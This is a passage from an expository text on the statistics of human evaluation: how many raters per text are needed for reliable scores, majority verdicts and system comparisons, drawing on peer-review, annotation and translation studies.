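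Something similar may have happened at the 2014 NeurIPS conference, where the organisers ran the same experiment with 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, divided the variance in about 6,000 review scores into 1.28 for the submitted paper, 0.24 for the reviewer's severity and 1.27 for the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. With severity removed, the submitted paper accounted for 50% of the variance. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores.

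But 0.50 is the expected correlation between two individual reviewers. For averages of three reviewers, the formula predicts 0.75, and the observed 0.55 is about three standard errors lower. This may be because most papers had only one committee, so the analysis would have attributed anything that committee's members shared, such as a discussion or a similar background, to the paper. The three-person committees in Cortes and Lawrence's simulation also agreed more than the real ones did, accepting about 63% of each other's choices compared with about 50%, although a gap of that size could be due to chance.

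Repeated ratings by one judge share errors too. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), AI judges gave the same grade 73% of the time when they marked an answer again, and averaging three attempts left the main results unchanged. The study also reports a reliability of 0.923 with two judges and 0.922 with six. The judges may have made the same errors, but a coefficient for agreement between individual judges would also stay flat, because it does not depend on panel size. We need to know which kind of coefficient the researchers calculated before concluding that extra raters are useless.

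### The spread of quality

Single-rater reliability depends on the texts as well as the raters. In the earlier essay-marking example, restriction of range lowered reliability from 0.80 for the whole class to 0.33 for the shortlist. A panel reliability of 0.90 would require three raters for the whole class but 18 for the shortlist.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, show how large this effect can be in grant review. In reviews from the NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences, they found reliabilities above 0.6 across the full range of proposals, but the estimate was often zero when they included only proposals of similar quality, especially the best ones. If reliability really were zero, then by the formula no number of reviewers could help.

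The narrow spread of quality probably also explains part of Forscher and colleagues' low figure. All 48 of their proposals eventually won funding, although half were early versions that had been turned down. If reviewers saw the full range of submissions, fewer than 48 of them would probably be needed to reach a reliability of 0.80. But funders often have to choose among good proposals, and the lower reliability may be the relevant one for that decision.

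### The same raters or different ones

Rater severity does not affect a ranking if every rater scores every text. If different people score different texts, severity counts as error, which lowers r and increases the number of raters needed. Forscher and colleagues calculated that rating the significance of proposed research with a reliability of 0.5 required 17 reviewers if only the ranking mattered, and 21 if the scores themselves had to be right.

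Su and colleagues' results show the same difference. The reliability of their full panels was 0.53 for positive feeling, lower than the correlation of 0.60 between half-panels, although averages from more readers should be more stable. This is probably because the reliability coefficient falls when some readers use higher numbers than others, while the correlation is unaffected.

Researchers who reuse someone else's ratings may not be able to tell which version applies. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) used two collections of essays with two raters each. According to the documentation, the raters for one collection were drawn at random from a pool of 26. The researchers couldn't tell from the documentation whether the same pair marked every essay in the other collection, so they had to assume that the raters varied.

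### Why the number of raters does not transfer

The right number of raters for one project can be badly wrong for another, because r depends on the texts, the pool of raters and the question. The table compares the materials above and a set of 11,075 drawings that people rated for creativity. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models draw, calculated the single-rater reliability for these drawings.

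| Material | Single-rater reliability | Raters for a panel reliability of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of word pairs | 0.57 | 3 |
| Creativity of drawings | 0.39 | 7 |
| Reasoning in analytical reports | 0.37 | 7 |
| Quality of conference papers | about 0.31 | 9 |
| Impact of grant proposals | about 0.08 | 48 |

A team that copied the three raters from the first row would get a reliability of only about 0.2 for the grant proposals.

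Even for the right material, the estimate of r may be too imprecise to give a single number of raters. In Marcoci and colleagues' study, the 95% interval for single-rater reliability ran from 0.27 to 0.50 despite 960 ratings, so reaching a reliability of 0.80 could take anywhere from 5 to 11 raters. *PainterBench* lists the number of ratings needed at several possible values of r, since r is unknown before data collection. A cautious team can plan for the lower end of the interval, or start with a few raters per text and add more if agreement is low.

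### Can averaging hide a badly defined task?

Wong and Paritosh acknowledge that some researchers will be uneasy about raising reliability by adding ratings instead of improving the instructions. That unease is reasonable because, under the formula, enough raters can bring R as close to 1 as we like whenever r is above zero. If r is only 0.02, two raters barely agree, but the average of 196 raters has a reliability of 0.80.

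A stable average may not measure anything anyone wanted to know. If half the pool judges accuracy and the other half judges vividness, a large panel's average will be a repeatable mix of the two, in proportions that depend on who is in the pool. A stable average can also include an error that most of the pool makes.

In Marcoci and colleagues' study, removing one faulty criterion improved reliability almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have. Their scoring guide had eight criteria, and raters agreed very little on whether a report made effective use of visual information. Without that criterion, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76. Keeping it and using six raters would have given 0.77. Raters also complained that some criteria combined several qualities and that the guide rewarded reports just for having headings. These problems can't be detected from the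 reliability of 0.90 for fifteen raters.

Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the single-rater figure alongside the panel figure, because the single-rater figure describes how consistently individuals carry out the task. They leave open whether the usual cut-offs for agreement should apply to panels. A cut-off for the panel figure alone would be a weak test of the task, because a team with a large budget could pass it by hiring more raters instead of improving the task.

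A task with a reliability of 0.57 for one rater and 0.80 for three produces averages as repeatable as a task with 0.08 for one rater and 0.80 for 48. Reporting both the single-rater and averaged figures shows how different the tasks are. The 0.08 could come from vague instructions or from differences in taste, so reading some of the raters' explanations would help before paying for another 40 people.

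## How many votes make a majority verdict dependable?

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how closely two panels' averages will match. An editor who puts two stories to a vote instead needs to know whether most readers would choose the winner. That depends on the number of voters and the size of the favourite's lead among all readers.

### One pair of texts

Suppose 60% of the pool prefers story A, and we draw three readers at random. All three choose A with a probability of 0.216 (0.6³), and exactly two do with a probability of 0.432 (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority therefore matches the pool's favourite 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single reader. The same binomial calculation works for any odd number of raters:

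| Pool's support for its favourite | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 85% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Two panels agree with each other even less often. When 60% of raters favor one text, two panels of three pick the same winner 54% of the time, and two panels of 25 do so 74% of the time.

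The number of raters needed grows quickly as the favourite's *margin*, the distance between its support and 50%, shrinks. In a panel of n raters, the favourite's share of the votes typically differs from its share in the pool by about 0.5/√n. This error has to be small compared with the margin, so if the margin halves, the error must halve too, which takes four times as many raters.

A panel needs about 0.41/margin² raters to be right 90% of the time, where the margin is the majority's share of support minus 0.5. That is about 10 raters when support is 70%, 41 when it is 60%, 164 when it is 55% and 4,100 when it is 51%. Few editors would pay 4,100 readers to detect a 51% preference between two stories, because so small a preference would be of little use to them.

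### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published a general version of this result in 1785. A jury chooses between two options, one of which is correct. If the jurors vote independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority is more likely to be right than a single juror. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%. If each juror's chance is below one half, a larger jury does worse. Jurors who are right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 35% of the time in a jury of three, and 15% in a jury of 25.

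When raters judge texts, we can define the "correct" answer as the one most of the pool prefers. A randomly chosen rater then has a better than even chance of being correct, unless the pool is evenly split, so adding raters makes the majority verdict more likely to match the pool's opinion. It makes the verdict more likely to be true only if most of the pool is right about the text.

The theorem also requires independent votes. Discussion between raters violates this condition, as does anything else that affects one panel but would not affect the next. If such an influence gives any two votes a correlation of 0.1, n votes are equivalent to only n/(1 + 0.1(n − 1)) independent ones. A panel of 25 is then equivalent to about 7 independent raters, and no panel is equivalent to more than 10. Raters who share a taste still vote independently if we draw them at random and they judge alone, since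 shared tastes are part of the pool's opinion.

### A whole set of texts

In a real collection, some pairs have a clear favourite and others barely have one. We can model this by letting p, the share of the pool that prefers A, vary from pair to pair. A convenient choice is the Beta(2,2) distribution, with density 6p(1 − p). It is symmetrical and peaks at p = 0.5, so even splits are the most common and near-unanimity is rare.

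In this model, p has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. Dividing that variance by the variance of a single vote (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) gives an alpha of 0.2, which is near the low end of the usual range for long texts.

The next step is to take the binomial result for each value of p and average over the distribution. Other distributions of the same family give other values of alpha, since Beta(a,a) has an alpha of 1/(2a + 1). The table shows how often a panel's majority matches the pool's:

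| Distribution of support | Alpha | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(5,5), mostly near 50% | 0.09 | 62% | 67% | 71% | 77% | 83% |
| Beta(2,2), a broad hump | 0.20 | 69% | 75% | 79% | 84% | 89% |
| Beta(1,1), evenly spread from 0 to 100% | 0.33 | 75% | 81% | 84% | 89% | 92% |
| Beta(½,½), mostly near 0 or 100% | 0.50 | 82% | 87% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

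In every row, agreement with the pool rises slowly as raters are added. With an alpha of 0.2, it takes about 35 raters to match the pool on 90% of pairs and about 140 to match it on 95%.

In the Beta(2,2) model, about four-fifths of a 25-rater panel's mistakes are on nearly even pairs, where the pool's support is between 40% and 60%. These make up about 30% of all pairs, and the panel is right on only 69% of them, compared with 97% of the rest. Adding raters therefore improves accuracy quickly at first, on the clear pairs, and then slowly, on the close ones.

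Many of the remaining mistakes do little harm. If the pool is split 52 to 48, a wrong verdict picks the story that 48% of readers prefer instead of the one that 52% prefer. The mistakes matter more to someone who publishes the verdicts as facts about each pair, because two panels of three would pick the same winner on only 67% of the pairs in this model, and two panels of 25 on about 84%.

Alpha alone does not determine how many raters we need. In the earlier example where 70% of readers prefer author type A in every pair, alpha can be 0, yet the majority of 25 raters is right 98% of the time. In the Beta(2,2) model, alpha is higher, but the majority of 25 raters is right only 89% of the time because readers are almost evenly split on more of the pairs.

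### What narrow votes are worth

Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce results from a 2023 study by Haber and colleagues, in which three people judged whether each of 15,000 online comments contained an attack. All three agreed on 49.4% of the comments, and they split two to one on the rest. Fleiss' kappa was 0.314.

These figures are very close to those of the Beta(1,1) model, in which half of all panels of three are unanimous and alpha is 0.33. In that model, a unanimous verdict matches the pool's majority 94% of the time, and a 2 to 1 verdict does so 69% of the time. If a dataset keeps only the winning label, its users cannot tell these two kinds of verdict apart.

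Small panels can also hide an even split. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) collected 40 safety ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations. About a quarter of the conversations received similar numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes, with 15 to 25 on each side. If the pool is evenly divided on a conversation, a panel of five will still be unanimous one time in 16.

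### How often labels change as votes accumulate

Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017), in *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, asked 25 online workers whether each of 600 forum replies was sarcastic. They had picked 400 of the replies because five to seven earlier workers had left the answer unclear. Alpha was 0.39. The researchers counted how many labels changed between an early total and 23 votes:

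| Votes at the start | Replies whose label had changed by 23 votes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 7 | 17 |
| 9 | 12 |
| 11 | 13 |
| 15 | 10 |

They conclude that most labels settle by about seven votes. These counts are probably too encouraging, because the final label includes the early votes, so an early label is more likely to match it than to match the label from a new panel. The counts also conflict with another result from the same study. On the 400 unclear replies, labels based on three votes matched the final labels only about 80% of the time, which implies about 80 changes, not 37. The 80% is closer to what we should expect. If support were evenly spread from 0 to 100% across replies, the majority of the first three votes would match the majority of all 23 on 83% of replies.

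Ratings of individual replies could change a lot when more workers judged them. None of the first six workers thought "And this is a bad thing?" was sarcastic, but 13 of the next 25 did. For a reply about gun bans, the count went from two out of five to all 25. A reversal this large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time for any given reply, but the first round covered 10,003 replies, so we should expect some.

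### Two committees, one paper

The NeurIPS experiments directly tested whether a second panel would repeat a verdict on a long text. Reviewers discussed the papers and senior members made the decisions, so the verdicts were not simple vote counts. The cutoff was also at roughly the top quarter of papers rather than at 50% support. The 2014 results come from Cortes and Lawrence, and the 2021 results from Beygelzimer and colleagues.

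| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Acceptances that the other committee repeated | 51% | 49% |
| Rejections that the other committee repeated | 82% | 85% |
| Chance-corrected agreement | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Raw agreement of 74% and 77% makes the decisions look more repeatable than they were, because both committees rejected most papers.

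How people described the 2014 result strongly affected reactions to it. Before the announcement, the median prediction on a forecasting site was disagreement on about 30% of papers, slightly more than the actual rate. Yet many researchers were shocked to hear that a second committee would have replaced about half the accepted papers, a figure calculated from the same four numbers as the overall disagreement rate.

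A second committee was much less likely to repeat an acceptance than a rejection. Two committees can easily agree to reject a paper far below the acceptance threshold, but many accepted papers were probably only just above it. Beygelzimer and colleagues' analysis suggests that decisions would be more arbitrary at a more selective conference. An editor who wants the best three stories out of a hundred faces the same problem.

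### Where three to five raters came from

Aroyo and colleagues call three to five raters per item common practice. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, report that many language datasets have three to five per comment. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit, papers gave the number of raters per item for only about 65% of rating tasks, so readers often can't tell how dependable a majority label is.

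Snow, O'Connor and colleagues gave small panels influential support in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008). They paid online workers to label short texts and compared their labels with experts'. In one task, ten workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. On average, the mean score of four workers correlated with the experts' scores as well as a single expert's did.

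The number of workers needed varied widely around that average. Two were enough to match an expert on anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten were not enough. Matching an expert was also a modest target, since one expert's scores correlated at only about 0.6 with those of the other experts. Swanson and colleagues cite a range of 2 to 10 workers from the same paper and use it to justify about seven labels per forum reply, rather than four.

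Majority votes worked well on Snow and colleagues' other tasks, which mostly had right answers. The majority of ten workers agreed with the expert label 89.7% of the time on whether one sentence followed from another, and 99.4% of the time on the meaning of the word "president" in a paragraph. The only mismatch on "president" was the expert's mistake. These results show that a few non-experts can label a headline or a sentence well, but they are weak evidence about how many readers should judge an essay, where there may be no right answer and a single judgement can take an hour.

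According to the paper, a panel of four is right exactly as often as a panel of three if a coin toss breaks ties.

### Giving some raters more weight

A simple majority gives careful and careless raters equal weight. If we know how accurate each rater is, we can do better by weighting each vote by log(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)). If one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. When the accurate rater says "sarcastic" and the other two disagree, the weighted vote goes to "sarcastic", which has an 80% chance of being right if both labels were equally likely to begin with. A rater who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of zero.

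Snow and colleagues measured raters' accuracy on items that experts had already labelled, and used it to weight their votes. The weighted votes were more accurate than a simple majority by an average of 4.0 percentage points at judging whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 points at judging the order of events.

The *Dawid–Skene* method, published in 1979, needs no expert labels. In outline:

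1. Take a first guess at each item's true label, for example from the majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each label when each label is true.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, report that this method has done well in comparative tests. A simple majority can work just as well if most raters are accurate and similar to each other. Swanson and colleagues tried three weighted methods on the sarcasm labels and found none clearly better than counting votes. One of the three tended to overestimate the reliability of workers who had labelled many replies.

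Weighting is riskier for questions of taste, because it treats disagreement with other raters as error. A rater who sincerely prefers plain prose, in a pool that mostly likes ornate prose, might side with the majority only 40% of the time. The formula would then give this rater a weight of −0.41, so each of their votes for a text would count against it. The result may be more stable, but it no longer estimates what the whole pool prefers. It is safer to identify careless raters with a few easy test pairs and count everyone else equally.

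In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to rankings of AI systems. They model each rater's errors as Dawid and Skene did, but give an uncertain item partial credit instead of forcing it into one category. They argue that a majority vote makes rankings unstable whenever one vote decides even a single item, because removing that rater can change that item's verdict.

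Flipped majority verdicts matter to a comparison of two systems only if the systems are close. In one of the researchers' datasets, three raters judged each sentence of a machine-written summary, and a single vote decided the verdict on about a third of the sentences. Yet majority voting ranked the two systems in the same order every time the researchers removed raters at random.

Their method had only a small advantage on real data. For six chatbots with about seven raters per answer, the standard deviation of a system's rank was 0.26 places with majority voting and 0.20 with their method. On a small medical dataset with two raters, their method was slightly less stable than majority voting. The total number of ratings may matter more than how researchers combine them. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) concludes from simulations that typical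 test sets have too few ratings to compare two models confidently.

### Stopping early on clear items

Clear items need few votes and close ones need many, so giving every item the same number wastes votes. The simplest way to use fewer is to stop as soon as the outcome is certain. If 25 raters vote one at a time, the result can't change once one text has 13 votes. Stopping then takes an average of 19 votes per pair in the Beta(2,2) model.

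Other rules save more by accepting a small risk that later votes would have changed the result. Swanson and colleagues recommend collecting three labels and going up to seven if the first ones are close. Another rule continues until one text leads by three votes. The table compares these rules in the Beta(2,2) model:

| Rule | Average votes per pair | Matches the pool's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 75% |
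| Always 5 | 5 | 79% |
| 3, then 4 more unless the first 3 agree | 5.4 | 81% |
| Always 7 | 7 | 81% |
| Stop at a lead of three votes | 6.7 | 85% |
| Always 11 | 11 | 84% |

Stopping once one text leads by three votes gives slightly better verdicts than a fixed panel of 11, with about 40% fewer votes. This rule needs an upper limit on votes, since a close pair could otherwise use up a large part of the budget. The researcher also has to choose the rule before seeing any votes, because someone who collects more votes only when the text they favor is losing can eventually get almost any result.

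Early stopping distorts the vote shares too. If 60% of the pool prefers A, the first three raters will all choose the same text 28% of the time, and the record will show a unanimous vote. Anyone who wants to know how strongly the pool prefers A should use a fixed number of raters.

### Reporting a split instead of a winner

A researcher can set a minimum lead in advance and report any pair that falls short of it as having "no clear favourite". With 25 raters, a common standard is 18 votes for one text, the smallest number for which the 95% interval around its support excludes an even split. In the Beta(2,2) model, 47% of pairs would meet this standard, and the named winner would be the pool's favourite in more than 99% of them. If the researcher also named the leader in each remaining pair, 79% of those verdicts would be right. That may be good enough for an editor who has to choose one story,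 but probably not for someone building a dataset of correct answers.

Reporting the vote count along with the verdict is important because "no clear favourite" can mean either that too few raters voted to tell or that opinion is divided. After a vote of 2 to 1, the 95% interval for the winner's support runs from about 21% to 94%, so we know almost nothing about the pool of raters. After a vote of 21 to 19, it runs from about 37% to 67%, which is reasonable evidence that opinion is divided.

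The same applies to scores. Suppose 20 readers rate a story from 1 to 5, and the five scores receive 8, 2, 0, 2 and 8 votes. The average is 3, a score that nobody gave. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use a measure of *polarization* that compares any second peak in the scores with the highest one. It is 0 when the scores form a single hump and 1 when the votes split equally between two scores that aren't adjacent. For this story it is (8 − 2)/8, or 0.75. They find that about 20 raters per item are enough to estimate how far such a split follows a known division among raters, such as gender. Five raters would form groups of three and two at best.

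## With a fixed budget, is it better to add raters or texts?

A team that can afford 600 ratings could collect one on each of 600 texts, 25 on each of 24 texts, or something in between. An editor judging one story needs all the ratings to be of that story. A team comparing two systems also has to consider which texts it tests, because a system may happen to do well on those and badly on others.

### The variance of an average score

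Suppose a team collects K ratings on each of N texts, and every rating comes from a different person. A system's average score will then differ from its true average, over all raters and all the texts it might write, for two reasons:

- The texts in the test may be better or worse than the system's usual work. *Text variance* (T) is how much the true averages of different texts vary.
- The raters may be more or less favourable than the pool. *Rating variance* (R) is how much individual ratings of the same text vary, through severity, taste and noise.

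The average covers N texts and N·K ratings, so:

variance of the mean = T/N + R/(N·K)

Adding a new text reduces the variance from both differences between texts and disagreement between raters, while adding another rating of an old text reduces only the variance from disagreement. With B ratings in total and K ratings per text, the variance of the average score is (K·T + R)/B, where T is the variance between texts and R is the variance between ratings of the same text. For a fixed B, this is lowest when each text gets one rating.

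The table applies this to 600 votes between two systems. Each "text" is a pair of answers, one from each system. Support varies between pairs as in the earlier Beta(2,2) model, where alpha is 0.2, so T is 0.05 and R is 0.20.

| Raters per pair | Pairs | Standard error of the win rate | Equivalent number of pairs with one vote each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 2.0 points | 600 |
| 3 | 200 | 2.4 points | 429 |
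| 5 | 120 | 2.7 points | 333 |
| 10 | 60 | 3.4 points | 214 |
| 25 | 24 | 4.9 points | 103 |

A system that wins 55% of the votes is clearly ahead if the votes are spread over 600 pairs, but the same result could easily be luck if the team paid for the same number of votes on only 24 pairs.

Repeat ratings waste less money when raters disagree more. Collecting K ratings per text takes 1 + (K − 1)r times as many total ratings as rating each text once to reach the same precision, where r is single-rater reliability. With three ratings per text, that is 40% more ratings if r is 0.2 and 120% more if r is 0.6. A team whose raters seldom agree loses little by collecting two or three ratings on some texts, and it needs those repeats to measure agreement.

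If the verdict concerns only a fixed set of texts, such as the entries in a competition, the team has no other texts to add, so it can only add raters.

### Expensive texts and long reading times

So far we have assumed that new texts are free. If obtaining a text costs c times as much as one rating, the best number of raters per text is about √(c(1 − r)/r).

Suppose a team pays a writer $100 for each story, compares it with an AI story that costs almost nothing, and pays each reader $20. If r is 0.2, the best number of readers per comparison, K, is between 4 and 5. With $6,000, the team can run 50 comparisons with one reader each, which gives a standard error of 7.1 points. It can instead run 30 comparisons with five readers each, which gives a standard error of 5.5 points.

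Long reading times, by contrast, make repeat ratings more expensive, because every new rater has to read the whole text. If the stories were longer and each reader cost $100, the best K would fall to 2. A comparison of AI research reports, which are cheap to generate but take an expert an hour to judge, should usually have one expert per report if only the average matters.

Sometimes a rater has to read a long source before judging anything, such as a novel that several systems have summarised. Giving that rater all the summaries of the novel saves time, which lowers the cost of each rating without adding raters.

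### A shared pool of raters

The formula also assumes that nobody rates more than one text. In practice, a few people often rate hundreds, and each may consistently favour one system, perhaps because it writes shorter answers. If these preferences have a variance of P and the study has J raters with equal workloads, the variance of the mean gains a third term, P/J, which adding texts does not reduce.

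Suppose raters differ in how often they prefer system A, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so P is 0.01. With 600 pairs and one vote on each, the standard error is 6.1 points if three people share the work, 2.7 if thirty do, and 2.0 if 600 people cast one vote each. With three people, the standard error would stay above 5.7 points no matter how many pairs they judged.

"More raters" can mean more people per text or more people in the whole study. For example, having 30 people each judge 20 pairs that no one else judges adds variety, but each pair still has only one rater.

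### Single or double ratings of translations

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used machine translation to compare rating more texts with collecting more ratings per text. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents, and a formula converted the errors into scores. The translations came from 15 English-to-German systems and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. For each document, three translators from a pool of seven (German) or six (Chinese) judged every system's version.

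The researchers drew subsets of these ratings to simulate smaller studies, then checked whether pairs of simulated studies agreed about which systems were better. A pair counted as agreeing only if one study confirmed the direction of every statistically significant difference in the other. Studies with one rating on each of n documents were consistently more stable than those with two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

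Riley and colleagues caution that the answer may differ when raters are noisier than these trained professionals. But for a plain average, the formula implies that noisier raters would shrink the advantage of adding new texts without reversing it.

How the researchers assigned texts to translators mattered more. The English–German rankings were about twice as stable when the same translator judged every system's version of a document as when the researchers assigned translations without this restriction. When one translator judges every version, a severe translator lowers every system's score.

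Averaging over texts also increased agreement between raters. On a single document, two translators' rankings of the systems had an average rank correlation of 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents that both had judged, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.85. The Chinese figure rose more, perhaps partly because each pair of translators shared about 90 documents, compared with at most about 50 for German.

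### Scoring systems against a majority label

Some systems label texts instead of writing them. For example, an automated judge may predict which of two stories most readers will prefer. Researchers usually collect several human votes per item, take the majority as the right answer, and count how often each system matches it.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied how to find the better of two systems that choose between two labels. They proved that, with a large enough budget, one vote on each of many items identifies the better system more often than a majority vote on each of fewer items. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings, including small budgets, and found no meaningful exception.

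For example, if each rater is right 75% of the time, the majority of three is right 84% of the time. This makes the expected gap between the two systems' scores 1.375 times as large as with one rater. But the same budget covers only a third as many items, which makes the random error about 1.73 times as large (√3). The error grows more than the gap, so the difference between the systems is harder to detect.

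The theorem assumes that a typical rater is more likely than not to match the pool's majority on each item, and that errors in the labels don't favour the worse system. It also assumes that new items cost little, which is reasonable for online comments but not for commissioned stories.

Single votes also give a poor measure of how good one system is. If a system matches the true majority 90% of the time and each vote does so 75% of the time, the system will match only 70% of the votes (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). The better system still tends to score highest, but its score is much too low. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several votes on a small sample to find out why people disagree and improve the instructions.

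### Matching the spread of opinion

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology reached a different conclusion for systems that should reflect how opinion divides. Suppose 70% of people call a comment toxic. One model answers "toxic" 70% of the time, as people do, and another always does. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each model's share of "toxic" answers and the raters' share when the model and the raters give the same number of responses.

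| Responses per comment | Model that matches the 70/30 split | Model that always answers "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 30 |
| 3 | 28 | 30 |
| 10 | 16 | 30 |
| 100 | 5 | 30 |

With one response per comment, the wrong model looks better. Adding more comments like this one would only make us more confident in the mistake, so the only way to correct it is to collect more responses per comment.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of choice with budgets of 100 to 50,000 responses and up to 500 responses per item. They fitted the simulation to five sets of human labels and compared two simulated models, one that answered as people do and one that gave some random answers. The table shows the smallest budget at which a significance test could tell the models apart, and the number of responses per item (K) that gave the clearest result at that budget.

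| Material | Match with the majority: budget | Best K | Match with the spread: budget | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness of texts, rated in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Point of view in tweets about jobs | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job changes in tweets about jobs | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

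Matching the majority usually took many items with one or two responses each, as Dorner and Hardt's theorem would suggest, while matching the spread took far more responses per item. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that measuring the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

The bottom row is the exception for majorities, but it is weak evidence because the simulated shares were off by about 9 percentage points on average. This question had 12 possible labels, so the average label's share was only about 8%.

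The best values of K are also less precise than they look. In one simulation with 2,500 toxicity ratings, the better model came out ahead on the measure of spread 86% of the time with one rating on each of 2,500 comments, 78% with five on each of 500, and 87% with 250 on each of ten. The smallest and largest K therefore worked about equally well. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the clearest significance test, the best K for spread was between 1 and 8 on all five datasets.

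*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, an earlier simulation by the same group, used numerical scores. One measure was the average distance between a model's mean score and the raters' mean score for each item. Even with 1,000 items, a significant result on this measure required at least 25 raters per item. Adding items helped more when the measure counted only how often each model came closer to the raters, because a small change in an item's score seldom changes which model is closer.

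In both simulations, a larger K increased both the number of raters and the number of responses from each model. A system that gives one fixed answer would benefit only from the extra raters, so these figures don't translate directly into a number of people to hire.

### Tracking raters across items

The two simulations treated every response as if it came from a new person. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption by resampling real ratings and tracking who gave them. This had a similar effect to adding P/J to the formula. For toxicity comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, the budget needed to compare two models by majority label rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings.

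For chatbot conversations, the results were less clear when the researchers tracked raters, and the budget was sometimes too small. When the two models were fairly similar, 25,000 ratings were enough without tracking, but even 50,000 were too few with it.

The best K for matching the majority was 40 for the chatbot conversations and 1 for the toxicity comments. This may be partly due to how much the items differ from one another. The distributions fitted in *Forest vs Tree* imply chance-corrected agreement of about 0.10 for the conversations and 0.27 for the comments. When agreement is lower, a single vote predicts the majority less reliably, and collecting repeat ratings instead of rating more items loses less information.

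The number of raters in the original data may matter more. All 123 raters had judged every conversation, but each comment had only five ratings. Drawing 40 ratings from those five mostly repeats the same opinions, so a large K could hardly have helped with the comments. When the researchers kept only five of the 123 raters, the results for conversations resembled those for comments.

The best K also depends on the method used to estimate it. For the same chatbot conversations, *Forest vs Tree* found a best K of 1 with responses simulated from a fitted distribution and 40 with resampled real responses. Neither number is a safe rule for new material, and the researchers did not test their recommendations by collecting new ratings.

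These studies address different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Riley and colleagues averaged scores to rank systems, Dorner and Hardt counted matches with a majority, and the advice to use more than ten raters mainly concerns the spread of opinion. A team that wants only an average can follow the formula, but testing whether an AI judge predicts which stories divide readers requires many readers per story.

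### From comments to long texts

Nearly all these data come from comments, tweets, chats and translations that people can judge quickly. The same arithmetic applies to essays and reports, but these values of K do not.

With a fixed budget, it is normally better to add texts before adding raters per text, because ratings of stories and reports are usually combined into an average or a win rate. At the agreement levels usual for long texts, about 0.15 to 0.55, collecting three ratings per text instead of one takes 30% to 110% more ratings in total to reach the same precision. Averaging over many pairs and readers can reveal an overall preference even when the results for individual pairs are unclear. For example, general readers clearly preferred fine-tuned AI excerpts overall, despite a kappa of 0.12.

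When passages come from long texts, it is easy to overcount the independent texts in a study. A dull plot or a weak narrator may affect every passage in a book, so fifty passages from ten books should not be counted as fifty independent texts. Riley and colleagues avoided this problem in their significance tests by keeping all the segments of a document together. Researchers can learn a good deal about ten books by studying them, but adding more passages from those books will not show how the same system would handle an eleventh.

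Rater pools are also more likely to be small when the texts need expert readers. If only three specialists can judge a set of philosophy essays, their shared or individual leanings may limit the result more than the number of essays does. Hiring a fourth specialist may then be better than buying more essays, even if nobody else reads the essays the fourth one judges.

### Do system rankings hold when another team repeats the study?

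The simulations reuse ratings from one group of people. A harder test is to repeat a whole evaluation with new raters, which is the purpose of ReproHum, a multi-university project. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repeats of six studies. The new raters judged outputs from the same systems, and the last column shows how many pairs of systems ranked in the same order as before.

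| What the raters judged | Systems | Raters in the repeat | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 3 | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries | 4 | 7 | 6 of 6 |
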